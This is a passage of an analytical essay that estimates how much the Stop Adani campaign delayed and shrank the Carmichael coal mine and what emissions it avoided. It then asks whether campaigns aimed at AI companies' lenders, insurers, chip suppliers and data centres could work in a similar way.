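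Lack of finance was most clearly the obstacle in the 17 months between Adani's investment decision in June 2017 and its announcement that it would fund the mine itself. If the 14 months before that decision are included, lack of finance delayed the mine by at most about two and a half years. Banks also had commercial reasons to refuse, so the campaign's pressure on lenders probably delayed the mine by between a few months and two years.

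Insurers and contractors may have added to this. Hauenstein and colleagues date the start of work on the railway to June 2020, a year after work on the mine began. During that year Adani was replacing insurers and negotiating with smaller contractors. This could explain some of the gap, but there is no direct evidence for it.

### The smaller mine

There is good evidence that a lack of lenders made the mine smaller. The Conversation reported in 2018 that Adani had failed to get finance from more than 30 banks and other lenders before it announced the reduced project. Hauenstein and colleagues write that the most drastic cut came after the company had failed to attract outside funding. It is uncertain how many of those lenders would have financed the mine if nobody had protested.

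Hauenstein and colleagues tested whether the mine was commercially viable, using a model of the world thermal coal market in which producers invest wherever they expect a profit. They entered Carmichael's costs and three forecasts of Asian coal demand, each assuming a different level of climate policy. In the model, no producer invested in the Galilee Basin under any of the forecasts, even at the lowest cost estimates.

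Hauenstein and colleagues' figures imply that mining the coal, carrying it to the coast and loading it would cost at least US$36 a tonne on the low estimates and US$53 on the high ones, before any construction costs. They consider the high estimates more realistic, and these would make Carmichael more expensive than every other major supplier to Asia. The coal also gives off less heat, so a power station would need about 1.2 tonnes of it to replace one tonne of standard Australian export coal.

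Adani opened the mine anyway, so the model is a poor guide to what this owner would do. Hauenstein and colleagues attributed the first sales to exceptionally high prices that they did not expect to last. But lenders who made similar calculations could easily have turned down a 60 Mtpa mine even without a campaign.

Adani's behaviour since then also suggests that a shortage of money was not the only reason for the smaller mine. The group has raised large sums from investors, yet it plans to expand the mine only to 16 Mtpa by about 2029. However, project finance would have put much of the risk on the lenders, and Adani may not want to take the same risk with its own money.

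Adani also probably would not have built a 60 Mtpa mine in the near future. One earlier version of the plan stopped at 40 Mtpa, and even when it sued Ben Pennings, Adani blamed protesters for a loss of only 20 Mtpa, not 50.

The campaign plausibly accounts for 10% to 50% of the reduction. Its share would be near 10% if nearly all the lenders would have refused on commercial grounds anyway. It would be near 50% if the public refusals mattered as much as everything else combined, which is most plausible for 2017 and 2018, when coal prices had recovered. Both percentages are judgements, since no study has measured the share.

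### The carbon dioxide avoided

The emissions that the campaign avoided each year through the smaller mine can be estimated as follows:

**(planned output − actual output) × share due to the campaign × share not replaced by other coal × CO2 per tonne of coal**

The last number follows from the coal's energy content. In evidence to the Land Court, Adani gave a figure of 5,200 kilocalories per kilogram, or about 21.8 gigajoules per tonne. Burning coal of this grade releases roughly 96 kg of carbon dioxide per gigajoule, so each tonne produces about 2.1 tonnes of CO2. Hauenstein and colleagues use a lower energy content of 4,950 kilocalories per kilogram, which gives 2.0 tonnes. Experts gave the Land Court an emissions estimate that also works out at about 2.0 tonnes.

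| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Planned minus actual output (60 − 10 Mtpa) | 50 | 50 |
| Share due to the campaign | 10% | 50% |
| Share not replaced by other coal | 10% | 50% |
| **Coal avoided, million tonnes a year** | **0.5** | **12.5** |
| **CO2 avoided, million tonnes a year** | **about 1** | **about 26** |

If the campaign had caused the entire reduction and no other coal had replaced any of it, its effect would be 105 million tonnes a year. The high case is a quarter of that figure, and the low case is a hundredth of it.

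Assuming a planned output of 30 Mtpa instead of 60 also lowers the range, to between 0.4 and 10.5 million tonnes a year. The planned expansion to 16 Mtpa would reduce the original estimates by 12%.

### Would other coal take its place?

When a large coal supplier leaves the market, the price rises slightly. Other mines then produce more, and some users burn less or switch to another source of power. Supporters of Australian coal argue that if Adani doesn't sell coal to India, someone else will. In the simplest form of this argument, they assume that buyers will burn the same amount whatever the price.

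How much of the missing coal other mines replace depends on how strongly they respond to price compared with coal users. If a 1% price rise led other mines to increase output by 0.9% and users to cut consumption by 0.1%, other mines would replace nine tenths of the missing coal, as in the low case. If output rose by 0.5% and consumption fell by 0.5%, other mines would replace half, as in the high case.

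Plenty of coal is available. Hauenstein and colleagues cite proposals worldwide for new thermal coal mines and expansions with a combined capacity of about 1,300 million tonnes a year, 26 times the reduction of 50 million tonnes a year at Carmichael. India burned 866 million tonnes of thermal coal in 2019 and mined 678 million tonnes itself. The Carmichael reduction would have been more than a quarter of India's imports but only about 6% of its consumption.

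Research by an opponent of the mine also suggests that replacement is common. In *The impact of Galilee Basin development on employment in existing coal regions*, the Australia Institute reasoned that extra coal would push down prices and displace production elsewhere. It estimated that large-scale mining in the basin would reduce employment in three older Australian coal regions by 12,500 jobs, including 9,100 in the Hunter Valley. The new mines would employ at most 9,800 people.

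If a larger Carmichael mine would have taken sales from the Hunter Valley, the smaller mine leaves those sales in place, which reduces the campaign's effect on global emissions. But the job figures probably overstate the tonnage displaced, because the new mines would have needed fewer workers per tonne. The think tank's forecast of lower prices also implies that power stations would have burned some extra coal.

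Carmichael's coal may become easier to replace if governments act more strongly on climate change. Hauenstein and colleagues cite research finding that ambitious climate policies would leave about half of Australia's existing coal capacity unused. With so many idle mines, another producer could fill almost any gap cheaply. The high case is more likely in a tight market, where replacing Carmichael's coal would mean building another mine.

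### Coal postponed and coal never mined

If the owner later digs up the same coal, a delay only postpones emissions. Delaying a 10 Mtpa mine by one year moves about 21 million tonnes of CO2 to a later date, before allowing for replacement supply. Because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, burning the coal a year or two later makes little difference to eventual warming. The coal stays in the ground only if something else stops the mining first, such as falling demand or the end of a permit.

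At 10 million tonnes a year, Adani would have mined about 0.7 billion of the planned 2.3 billion tonnes by 2090, when its federal approval expires. At 16 million tonnes a year from 2029, it would have mined a little under half. In theory, then, the mine's smaller size leaves more than a billion tonnes in the ground.

Adani could still mine that coal, and its railway can carry 40 Mtpa. A long period of high prices could make a larger mine worthwhile, and expanding would undo part of the reduction. A collapse in demand could close even the present mine early. If the reduction lasted for 30 years, it would total about 790 million tonnes of CO2 in the high case and about 32 million in the low case.

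### The other Galilee Basin mines

Campaigners feared that Carmichael would open the basin to many other mines. In December 2014 there were 14 proposals, including Carmichael, according to Bioregional Assessments' *2.3.4.1 Developing the coal resource development pathway*, a federal government study. None of the other 13 is known to have opened. The table covers the five most advanced.

| Project | Planned output | What happened |
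|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Not given here | Approved by Queensland, but no railway followed; still on the state's list of applications in March 2023 |
| Kevin's Corner | 30 Mtpa | Approved by Queensland, but planned to use Alpha's railway; still on the list in March 2023 |
| South Galilee | Not given here | Still on the list in March 2023 |
| China Stone | 55 Mtpa | The federal government cancelled the application in May 2023 |
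| Waratah Coal's Galilee Coal Project | Up to 56 Mtpa before processing | Queensland refused it in April 2023 |

The list comes from Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 302* (2023), in which the resources minister named 16 new coal mines under assessment. A mine's inclusion is weak evidence that the company still intends to build it.

Several of these projects were in trouble before campaigners put much pressure on Carmichael's lenders. In June 2013, IEEFA's *Stranded* used that word for the Alpha project. Aurizon had planned a railway line for Alpha and its neighbours, but in February 2016 it wrote off the A$30 million it had invested. Renew Economy's *Aurizon write downs signal end for Hancock’s Galilee Basin coal projects* called the mines "all but officially dead". Two years later, Aurizon also withdrew its request for a federal loan for a Galilee railway, according to NAIF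 (2018).

Campaigners had chosen the Galilee Basin partly because its economics were weak. Market Forces called it an "economic dead horse" and thought this made it one of the most logical places in Australia to fight fossil fuels. The strategy was sensible, but it makes the campaign's influence harder to judge, because many projects that are already likely to fail will do so whether or not the pressure works.

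China Stone seems to have failed because its owner, MacMines, neglected it. InDaily Qld's *Zero tolerance* (2023) reported that the federal government asked MacMines in 2018 for more information about threatened species and water, and that more than four years later it had received nothing. Even opponents of the project, in The Australia Institute's *China Stone and Range mines lapsed*, described it as a "zombie" mine that had stalled years earlier.

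#### The Waratah Coal case

Clive Palmer's Waratah Coal was still seeking approval for its mine, and opponents stopped it in court. In April 2022 the Land Court of Queensland began a seven-week hearing, which included evidence from Indigenous witnesses in the Torres Strait, whose islands are exposed to rising seas. On 25 November the court recommended that the state refuse both the mining lease and the environmental authority.

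The court found that the mine's emissions would affect the human rights of future generations in Queensland. The mine would have caused roughly three times Australia's total annual emissions over its lifetime, according to The Star's *Billionaire drops Australia coal mine appeal* (2023). Environmental Law Australia calls the rejection a first for the state and a dramatic change from the approach the Land Court took when it recommended Carmichael's lease.

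Queensland followed the recommendation and refused the environmental authority on 3 April 2023 (Queensland Department of Environment and Science, *Waratah Galilee Coal Mine EA refused*, 2023). Palmer dropped one appeal in February 2023 and another in November (Martinich, *Palmer drops Qld appeal against coal mine refusal*; The New Daily, 2023). Another company, Zeph Investments, was meanwhile claiming A$41.3 billion from Australia over Waratah's exploration permits in the basin, under free trade agreements. The federal Attorney-General's Department called the claims "unsubstantiated".

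Banks and insurers did not directly influence the court's decision. Stop Adani may have contributed to it by making the Galilee Basin well known and building support for groups that went to court, but any such effect is impossible to measure.

A solicitor for the objectors predicted that the ruling would influence future cases about any coal mine, but its influence has been limited. In October 2026 the same court recommended approval of Whitehaven Coal's Winchester South mine, which would produce 17 million tonnes a year in Queensland's Bowen Basin, according to The Queenslander's *Court approves coalmine despite environmental concerns* (2026). About 11 million tonnes of that would be for steelmaking, so the two mines aren't fully comparable.

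The evidence that the campaign deterred other owners from opening mines in the Galilee Basin is weak, though there is one good argument that it did. By 2022 Adani had built a railway with spare capacity, and coal prices were at record highs, yet no other company started a mine. Owners who had watched Adani lose banks, insurers and contractors had reason to expect the same, and Westpac's policy would have excluded them too. But a new mine takes years to build and decades to pay off, so one year of high prices may not have been enough to justify starting one.

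### Did the coal policies last?

The campaign can claim some credit for Westpac's 2017 policy, but its link to policies elsewhere is much weaker. Banks and insurers around the world adopted coal policies after the 2015 Paris Agreement, under pressure from many campaigns, investors and regulators. Carradori and colleagues found that insurers with such policies cut back on US coal mines, so the policies could have effects whatever prompted them.

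JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs are on Market Forces' list of companies that ruled out Carmichael, and both have since dropped general commitments against funding coal. PBS reported that JPMorgan had announced in February 2020 that it would not finance new coal mines, or the purchase or expansion of existing ones. It also refused to serve companies that earned most of their revenue from mining coal.

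In October 2025 JPMorgan moved all of these to a list of activities that it considers case by case, "in line with its risk appetite and commercial interests". *Director Voting Research Note JPMorgan Chase* (2026) shows the old and new wording side by side. In it, the responsible-investment group ShareAction urged shareholders to vote against the bank's chairman.

Goldman Sachs had made a weaker commitment from the start. Its 2023 policy was to "generally forgo" financing that directly supported new thermal coal mines. In December 2025 it replaced this with extra environmental and social checks, according to ShareAction's *Director Voting Research Note Goldman Sachs* (2026).

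Either bank may still refuse to lend to Carmichael under the new wording, since a bank can reject one mine without having a general rule. But the change shows how easily 32 of the refusals on Market Forces' list could lapse, because they rest only on a general policy that the company can withdraw.

Banks' lending did not always match their policies. ShareAction reports that JPMorgan's support for the coal sector rose from US$1.5 billion in 2022 to US$1.7 billion in 2024, while its strictly worded coal policy was still in force. Goldman Sachs, under a looser policy, almost halved its thermal coal financing over the same period. JPMorgan's old rule also did not cover diversified companies, so the bank could probably still have lent to Carmichael's parent company, Adani Enterprises.

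Other American banks kept their limits. Morgan Stanley still excludes finance for new thermal coal mines, and Citigroup has promised that by 2030 it will end its loans to companies that earn at least a quarter of their revenue from thermal coal mining. According to Banking Dive (2026), 44 of the 65 large banks in the 2026 *Banking on Climate Chaos* report had a coal policy, only two fewer than a year earlier. This count does not show whether the banks follow their policies.

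The report's lending figures look worse. The report, by a coalition of campaign groups, found that finance for coal mining expansion rose 77% in 2025 to US$84 billion, according to Rainforest Action Network's *Global banks financed fossil fuels with $8.7 trillion since the Paris Agreement* (2026). The two American banks' policy changes do not explain the rise. JPMorgan changed its policy only in October and Goldman Sachs in December, and DeSmog's *Fossil Fuel Financing Surged to $906 Billion in 2025* (2026) reported that most coal expansion finance went to Chinese companies. JPMorgan told DeSmog that its own data were more accurate than outsiders' estimates.

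Among the banks that had turned down Carmichael or its port, BNP Paribas cut its total fossil fuel financing by 28% in 2025, while Standard Chartered increased its financing by 28%, Deutsche Bank by 20% and HSBC by 16%. These totals include oil and gas, so they can't show whether any of the four banks changed its position on coal.

Politics is the most likely reason for the American retreat. Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025) reports that the six largest US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had committed to cutting the emissions they finance, in the weeks after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. The alliance collapsed in October 2025, the month JPMorgan changed its policy. Campaigners had put pressure on banks to stop funding coal, but politicians then pressed them not to refuse it. Because the banks' policies were voluntary, they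 would last only while the pressure from campaigners was stronger.

Some campaigners who targeted American banks have changed tactics as a result. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Deals Have Net-Zero Activists Axing Playbook* (2026) describes months of protests outside Citigroup's headquarters in 2024. The bank then increased its fossil fuel financing but kept its coal limits.

### The coal expansions that drew less attention

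Australian governments were still approving coal projects in 2026. In September BHP won approval to extend its Saraji mine in Queensland, according to Queensland Conservation Council's *"Devastating" coal mine expansion approved as super El Niño looms*. On 3 December The Queenslander's *Green light for state’s largest coal mine expansion* (2026) reported that the federal government had approved an extension of Glencore and Yancoal's Hunter Valley Operations mine in New South Wales. The owners may extract about 430 million tonnes of coal by 2045. Carmichael would take 33 years to produce that much at its 2024–25 rate.

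Campaigners estimate that the Hunter Valley extension will cause about 800 million tonnes of emissions. That is close to the high estimate for a smaller Carmichael mine over 30 years, although the campaigners' figure doesn't account for the coal that other mines would supply if the extension did not go ahead.

Opponents of another New South Wales mine, Mount Pleasant, won a High Court ruling in October that authorities must consider the emissions from burning exported coal. The next month, the state passed a law letting the mine's expansion proceed, at up to 16.5 million tonnes a year until 2032, as MiningMX's *New South Wales passes law to allow major coal mine expansion* (2026) reported. After the High Court ruling, a state premier promised to tighten laws protecting fossil fuel projects, according to The Queenslander's *‘Bulletproof’* (2026).

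These approvals raise the question of whether the movement devoted too much money and attention to fighting one mine. The full cost is unknown because several groups paid for the campaign separately, but supporters contributed A$1.2 million to Ben Pennings' legal costs alone. The convoy also hurt the campaign politically in Queensland. The bigger drawback was probably the amount of attention the mine took up. By May 2017 a Labor politician was calling Adani "the litmus test" of whether someone took climate change seriously, according to Environmental Law Australia.

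Extensions received less scrutiny even though they made up most of the new coal proposals by 2025, according to The Australia Institute's *New year, new minister, new proposals* (2025). Even Westpac's 2017 policy did not cover them.

The same effort may not have achieved more elsewhere. An established mine already has a railway, a workforce and income to pay for its own expansion, so its owner depends less on new lenders. Closing it also threatens existing jobs, whereas Carmichael's were only promised. Many volunteers joined because a huge new mine near the Great Barrier Reef was easy to understand and oppose, and some of them would probably never have campaigned against a mine extension in the Hunter Valley.

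## AI companies' lenders, insurers and suppliers as targets

No known campaign has tried to cut an AI company off from its lenders, insurers and suppliers the way Stop Adani tried to with the Carmichael mine. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe have mostly written proposals or put pressure on AI companies directly. Americans who object to data centres' noise, water use and effect on electricity bills have helped stop dozens of projects, usually through their local governments. None of these efforts takes Stop Adani as its model, so the comparisons below are inferences.

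### Proposals and campaigns about catastrophic risk

In 2023 Jamie Harris, who had studied the history of several social movements, argued that people worried about AI should learn from animal welfare groups. Those groups had won about 3,000 new company policies in ten years. Of the companies whose deadlines to stop using eggs from caged hens had passed, 88% had kept their promise. Harris wanted permanent organisations with paid staff to start with friendly meetings and use bad publicity if a company resisted.

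Most of Harris's examples involved pressure on the company whose conduct campaigners wanted to change. One example, in which opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs, was closer to Stop Adani. Harris also suggested that Microsoft might be more vulnerable than a specialised company like OpenAI, because campaigners could call for a boycott of everything Microsoft sells.

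Tyler Johnston, who had worked on corporate campaigns at the animal welfare group The Humane League, founded the Midas Project to try this approach on AI. Its first major target was Cognition, a start-up then worth about $2 billion that makes an autonomous coding agent. The Midas Project called on Cognition itself to publish a policy for testing its products for dangers, but it also asked volunteers to email and call "stakeholders" whom it did not name.

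One critic thought Cognition was the wrong target because it built on other companies' models, and the companies that trained those models posed the greatest dangers. Johnston replied that those companies were too big for a new group to beat, and that animal campaigners had also started small, with local restaurants. 350.org Australia had done the opposite by targeting the country's largest bank.

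Another critic doubted that a company selling software to other businesses would care much about public opinion. Johnston answered that animal welfare groups had done best against catering companies, which also sell to institutions, because a single university or hospital could take away a contract worth millions. A lab's large customers might therefore also be worth approaching.

Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Financing Our Final Hour*, considered whether campaigns like those against investment in fossil fuels and nuclear weapons could reduce other catastrophic risks. They concluded that such campaigns work best when they are well organised, there is an obvious villain and a better alternative to invest in, and investors have real influence. For advanced AI, they rated investors' influence "medium". They rated both the villain and the better alternative "mixed", partly because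 the same companies were developing dangerous systems and researching safety. They found no existing campaign to redirect investment away from dangerous AI.

Their chapter also explains that investors have the most influence when they can refuse a company new money, whether it is raising that money through bonds, private investment or an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. An investor who sells existing shares on the stock market passes them to another investor, and the company loses no money. Campaigners at Carmichael likewise had their best chance before a partner company signed a contract.

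Kemp and colleagues wanted investors to start by agreeing guidelines with the companies rather than boycotting them, because AI has both good and bad uses. The guidelines could, for example, require companies to disclose contracts in areas of concern. Investors could then put more pressure on companies that refused or broke the guidelines.

### The data centre protests

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, large buildings full of computer servers. Residents who oppose them usually cite rising electricity bills, scarce water, noise, land use, tax breaks and distrust of technology companies (Spotlight PA, 2026). By May 2026, 188 local groups in 40 states opposed data centres (Fortune, 2026). In August, *Landlords, electricity, municipal pushback weigh on data center lending* (Donoghue, 2026) reported more than 200 active moratoriums, or temporary bans, in 43 states.

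Some of the organisers came from the climate movement. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026) describes how Saul Levin, campaigns director of a Green New Deal coalition that closed at the end of 2025, turned to helping opponents of data centres. In September 2026 the organisers of the *Unplug AI Week of Action* planned rallies at the New York offices of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, and at a gas power plant. The sponsors included Stop the Money Pipeline, a coalition that presses financial companies to stop funding fossil fuels, and several groups from the 350 network. The programme included no protest against banks or insurers, although these groups knew how to campaign against both.

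Opponents may have had better options than putting pressure on lenders. A county can refuse to rezone a site, and no other county can overrule it, whereas a developer that loses one bank can try another. Opponents have also gone to court. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI under the Clean Air Act, alleging that turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, were running without permits.

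A few politicians have combined residents' concerns with fears about AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause large AI data centres until Congress passes comprehensive AI safety legislation. Brookings, a think tank, reports that the bill has gained little support.

The two causes could easily diverge, however. A developer might satisfy the neighbours by paying for its own power supply, or by moving to a county that wants the tax revenue, but neither would reassure someone who fears what the models could do. A cancelled data centre is therefore not necessarily a success for AI safety, just as moving coal production from Carmichael to the Hunter Valley would do little for the climate.

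### How lenders have responded

Lenders have noticed the protests. In August 2026 senior bankers told Reuters that they were looking closely at community concerns and leaning towards projects in more welcoming states. One source said these concerns were part of a bank's credit risk assessment, its judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. The Reuters report, published by Idaho Business Review as *US banks scrutinize data center financing amid community opposition* (2026), also says that banks remained keen to invest.

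Goldberg (2026) writes in *Data Center Backlash Fogs Finance Picture For New Projects* that many lenders would not provide money until developers gave them more assurance about local obstacles. But Crosman (2026) found in *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* that opposition was not slowing down six of the largest American banks, though it was making them rethink how they manage risk. Both can be true, because a bank may delay its loan to a disputed project until the permits arrive and still lend as much as before overall.

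Three of those six banks, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup, refused in 2014 to fund the expansion of Carmichael's coal port. They had little to lose then, but AI has become a major source of business for them. They also show no sign of having adopted general policies against financing data centres. Residents made lenders cautious without asking them to promise anything, because a data centre that never gets its permits earns nothing to repay a loan.

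Reuters, citing the research firm Data Center Watch, reported that at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion "faced local opposition" in the first three months of 2026. Spotlight PA gives the same figures for projects that were "stalled or blocked", which is a much stronger claim. Fortune reported that more than 20 projects ended in that quarter, compared with 25 in all of 2025 and six in 2024. Most of the 75 had therefore probably not ended.

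The $130 billion is about 2% of the more than $6 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects large technology companies to spend on AI through 2030. This comparison understates the opposition, since the $130 billion covers only one quarter and only the United States. Still, protests would have to stop many more projects, not just delay them, to reduce the total much.

Reuters described four disputed projects and what was known about their finance.

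| Project | Finance | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta data centre, El Paso, Texas | JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and others managed a $12.3 billion bond sale for Meta's partner | Some residents opposed it; Meta was talking to them |
| Related Digital campus for Oracle, Saline Township, Michigan; $16 billion | Bank of America was an adviser and helped structure the deal | Going ahead despite opposition |
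| CyrusOne data centre, Sangamon County, Illinois; $500 million | CyrusOne said it had the money, without giving details | Residents opposed it |
| QTS Digital Gateway, Prince William County, Virginia | QTS had not approached banks for a loan, according to a source | Terminated after strong opposition |

Pressure on banks can't explain the one cancellation, because QTS had not yet asked them for money. Rogelberg (2026) reported that the developer Natelli withdrew plans for a 250-megawatt data centre in North Carolina after protests and petitions, blaming changes to the zoning rules. In August, Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that "Capital alone no longer clears a site", drawing a similar lesson about local approval (Fortune, 2026).

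Lenders can protect themselves without turning a borrower away. CyrusOne had a $9.7 billion credit facility, and a source told Reuters that part of it could pay for new construction only once all permits and leases were in place. Under terms like these, residents who block a permit also keep the borrower from using that money for construction.

The closest parallel to the Australian bank protests was in Franklin County, Missouri. The family that runs Bank of Washington, a local bank with assets of $1.2 billion, had agreed to sell 644 acres to a data centre developer. Residents picketed the bank's headquarters and urged customers to close their accounts, according to American Banker's *Missouri bank faces call for boycott over data-center controversy*. The chief executive, L.B. Eckelkamp Jr., said the bank had not lost a significant amount of deposits but would not disclose how many accounts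 had closed.

Eckelkamp also said the land sale had nothing to do with the bank. In April 2026 the county's planning commission voted 8 to 1 to approve the rezoning, leaving the final decision to another body. The boycott faced two difficulties that the campaign against Westpac did not, because the family had already signed a contract and would itself have to give up the proceeds of the sale. Westpac only had to decline a loan it had never promised.

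### Which partners could a lab replace?

An AI lab depends on several kinds of partner company, and some of these partners own part of the lab. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Partner | Substitutes | What leaving would cost the partner | Does it own part of the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | A handful | A very large customer | Often |
| Chip maker | Very few | Little in sales while chips are scarce, but possibly its stake's value | Sometimes |
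| Data centre builder | Many | Little before signing, a great deal afterwards | Rarely |
| Bank or private lender | Many | Interest, fees and future business | Banks rarely; investment funds sometimes |
| Insurer | Many for buildings, fewer for claims about AI | Premiums | Rarely |
| Share underwriter | Several large banks | Fees and future business | Sometimes, through other parts of the bank |

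#### Cloud providers and chip makers

Few cloud providers can supply the computing power a leading AI lab needs, so losing one would hurt the lab. But Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Asking Microsoft to abandon OpenAI is therefore more like asking Adani's ports company to refuse the Carmichael mine than asking a bank to do so.

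These companies have other customers to think about, as Harris noted about Microsoft, and local opposition also matters to them. In October 2025 Microsoft told investors that "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" could delay its infrastructure, GlobeSt (2026) reported. A cloud provider might well give up a site, or change how it gets power and water, long before it dropped an AI lab as a customer.

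Chip makers have even fewer substitutes. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and although Google and Amazon design their own, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips. A refusal by TSMC would harm a lab more than the loss of any bank, but it is very unlikely because TSMC would have to turn away some of its most valuable customers. Nvidia has also invested in several labs, so their failure would hurt it as both an owner and a supplier.

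#### Builders, banks and private lenders

Data centre builders resemble the contractors at Carmichael in that many firms can do the work. A developer can also respond to protest by dropping one lab and leasing the same building to another, which changes only who uses the computers.

Lenders are easy to replace because they already share the largest loans. In December 2025, 11 lenders shared a $6.92 billion loan to QTS (S&P Global, 2026), an average of about $630 million each. If one of them had refused, the other ten would have needed to lend roughly $63 million more each. Adani's original plan was much harder to finance, at a time when Australian banks were putting an average of A$65 million into each coal mining deal.

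Banks can lend only a limited amount to one company, and some have struggled to sell their data centre loans to other investors, according to eMarketer's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*. Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* reports that data centre operators are turning increasingly to private credit. Private funds are already heavily involved. Americans for Financial Reform's *We’re helping take on BIG TECH’S UNCHECKED AI EXPANSION* (2026) says Wall Street firms drive up to 90% of deals in the sector, though the figure comes from a campaign email and "up to" could mean much less.

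Carmichael's coal port also ended up borrowing from private funds, at 9.5% interest. Campaigners find these funds harder to pressure than banks because the funds have no branches or household depositors. But many invest money for pension funds, whose members might object.

Financial supervisors could have more effect than protesters. In November 2026 officials at the European Central Bank were considering a review of data centre lending, which might include on-site inspections of banks' cash-flow estimates and collateral (EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks*). The officials were worried about losses rather than AI safety or water, but if supervisors made such loans more expensive for banks to hold, campaigners would find the banks easier to persuade. Government restrictions on building do not necessarily have this effect. Pape (2026), in *New York's data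 center freeze misses the credit markets*, points out that the state's order stopped new projects there without affecting the loans and bonds already paying for data centres.

#### Insurers

Some insurers have begun to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Insurers have little data for pricing these risks, and one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. No known campaign asked for the exclusions, so they are not evidence that pressure on AI insurers works.

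An exclusion for a chatbot's mistakes also leaves an insurer free to cover a data centre against fire, which is the kind of risk campaigners would probably target first. Losing this ordinary cover could be more serious, because banks review a project's insurance before they lend. Carmichael's owner was able to take on some of its contractors' risk when insurers refused to cover them. A developer that depends on a loan might not have that choice, although a very large technology company would.

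#### Share underwriters

When a company first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), investment banks called underwriters find buyers and often guarantee the sale. An IPO gives campaigners a short period in which the company needs new money and must disclose its risks. In an article for Fortune (2026), EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations, said it had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make OpenAI disclose the risks in how it is governed. The coalition thought the SEC should pause the IPO or attach conditions until OpenAI did so.

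A group of state attorneys general also asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. Neither group's request depended on persuading an underwriter to leave. That was probably sensible, because only the SEC can approve the documents, while several banks normally share an IPO, and if one left, the others would readily take over its role.

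After an IPO, an AI company can spend the money it raised on almost anything. The underwriters could not keep that money out of a particular data centre, just as the banks behind Adani's other bonds could not rule out that they were helping to pay for the Carmichael mine.

### A data centre is more like a mine than a lab is

Like the Carmichael mine, a single data centre needs a site, permits, a power connection, contractors and often a construction loan. Opponents can identify its location, and a delay leaves the developer paying for land and staff before the project earns any income. If the data centre has only one intended tenant, its lenders also face the risk that the tenant will no longer want it when it opens.

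Adani could not move its coal, but a data centre developer can build elsewhere, and bankers' preference for states that welcome data centres makes this more likely. An AI lab also uses many data centres and can shift work between them, so losing one planned site may only delay it. Moving is not easy, though, because suitable sites with enough electricity are scarce, and protests in many places at once would make them scarcer.

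The commercial outlook for data centres is also very different from Carmichael's. Many banks had doubts about the mine before campaigners arrived, and the low price of coal meant that refusing to lend cost them little. A senior banker at a foreign lender told Reuters that investors were becoming comfortable with the risk of cancelled data centres because they expected demand for computing to stay high. Intelligize's *Data Centers Getting Easier to Finance, Harder to Build*, which is based on company filings, states a similar conclusion in its title.

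This could change quickly if AI companies' income fell short of their lenders' expectations. Banks would then have the same mixed motives as in 2015, and a protest might persuade a doubtful lender to refuse publicly to lend. The Carmichael campaign suggests that it is worth preparing for such a moment, since banks' early refusals probably mattered most later, when the project had become more attractive.

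Partners' shared interest in growth is harder to overcome. A contractor at Carmichael earned a fee whether or not Adani grew into a larger coal company. A cloud provider that owns part of a lab gains from the rent the lab pays, the rising value of its stake in the lab and the products it can build with the lab's models. All of these gains give the provider reason to resist a campaign rather than concede to it.

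### Does falling behind have a limit?

Johnston raised a deeper objection to Harris's proposal in 2023. A food company that gives up eggs from caged hens pays somewhat more for one ingredient, so it can calculate the maximum cost of conceding. An AI company that slows down to meet campaigners' demands could lose its place in an enormously valuable market. Johnston gave the example of Google, which had held more than 90% of web search for years but still treated it as an emergency when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing. If the possible loss has no limit, no protest could cost the company enough to outweigh it.

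Harris replied that the same race makes a lab more vulnerable. If a few months' delay could make a lab lose its lead, even a campaign that only threatens to cause one is a serious threat. Harris also thought it was easier to disrupt a company's business, for instance by forcing a local pause in some of its AI development, than to persuade it to change its behaviour. Johnston accepted much of this and later wrote that competition between labs might make small disruptions more damaging.

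Another participant in the discussion objected that AI is unlike other businesses because, if the technology could kill everyone, the people who run the companies have a personal reason to stop, whatever the profit. That is true only for executives who believe the danger is real and that their own restraint would reduce it. An executive who expects a competitor to build the same system anyway can fear AI and still carry on.

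Johnston's argument applies much less to many of the lab's partners. A bank that refuses to lend to a data centre loses the interest and fees on one loan, and perhaps some later business, but it does not lose the race to build advanced AI. This is the best reason for campaigning against partners instead of the lab. The reason is weakest for Microsoft, Nvidia and other partners that own part of a lab, and these partners are also the hardest to replace.

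Because the lab is in a hurry, it also has a reason to pay whatever a replacement charges. Suppose it expects a new data centre to earn $5 billion a year, and its bank refuses to lend $10 billion for the building. A private fund offers the money immediately at an interest rate 2 percentage points higher, which adds $200 million a year. The lab would take the expensive loan, because each week of waiting for a cheaper one would cost it almost $100 million in earnings, and about two weeks of waiting would cost as much as a year of the extra interest.

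If the lab could find no lender for six months, though, it would lose about $2.5 billion. So in these invented figures, the campaign's effect depends almost entirely on whether anyone else will lend, rather than on how much more they charge. A few refusals would accomplish little. If nearly every lender refused, the effect could be large for a lab without the cash to build for itself, but campaigners never got that many refusals even against a coal mine.

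### Could the pressure make AI less safe?

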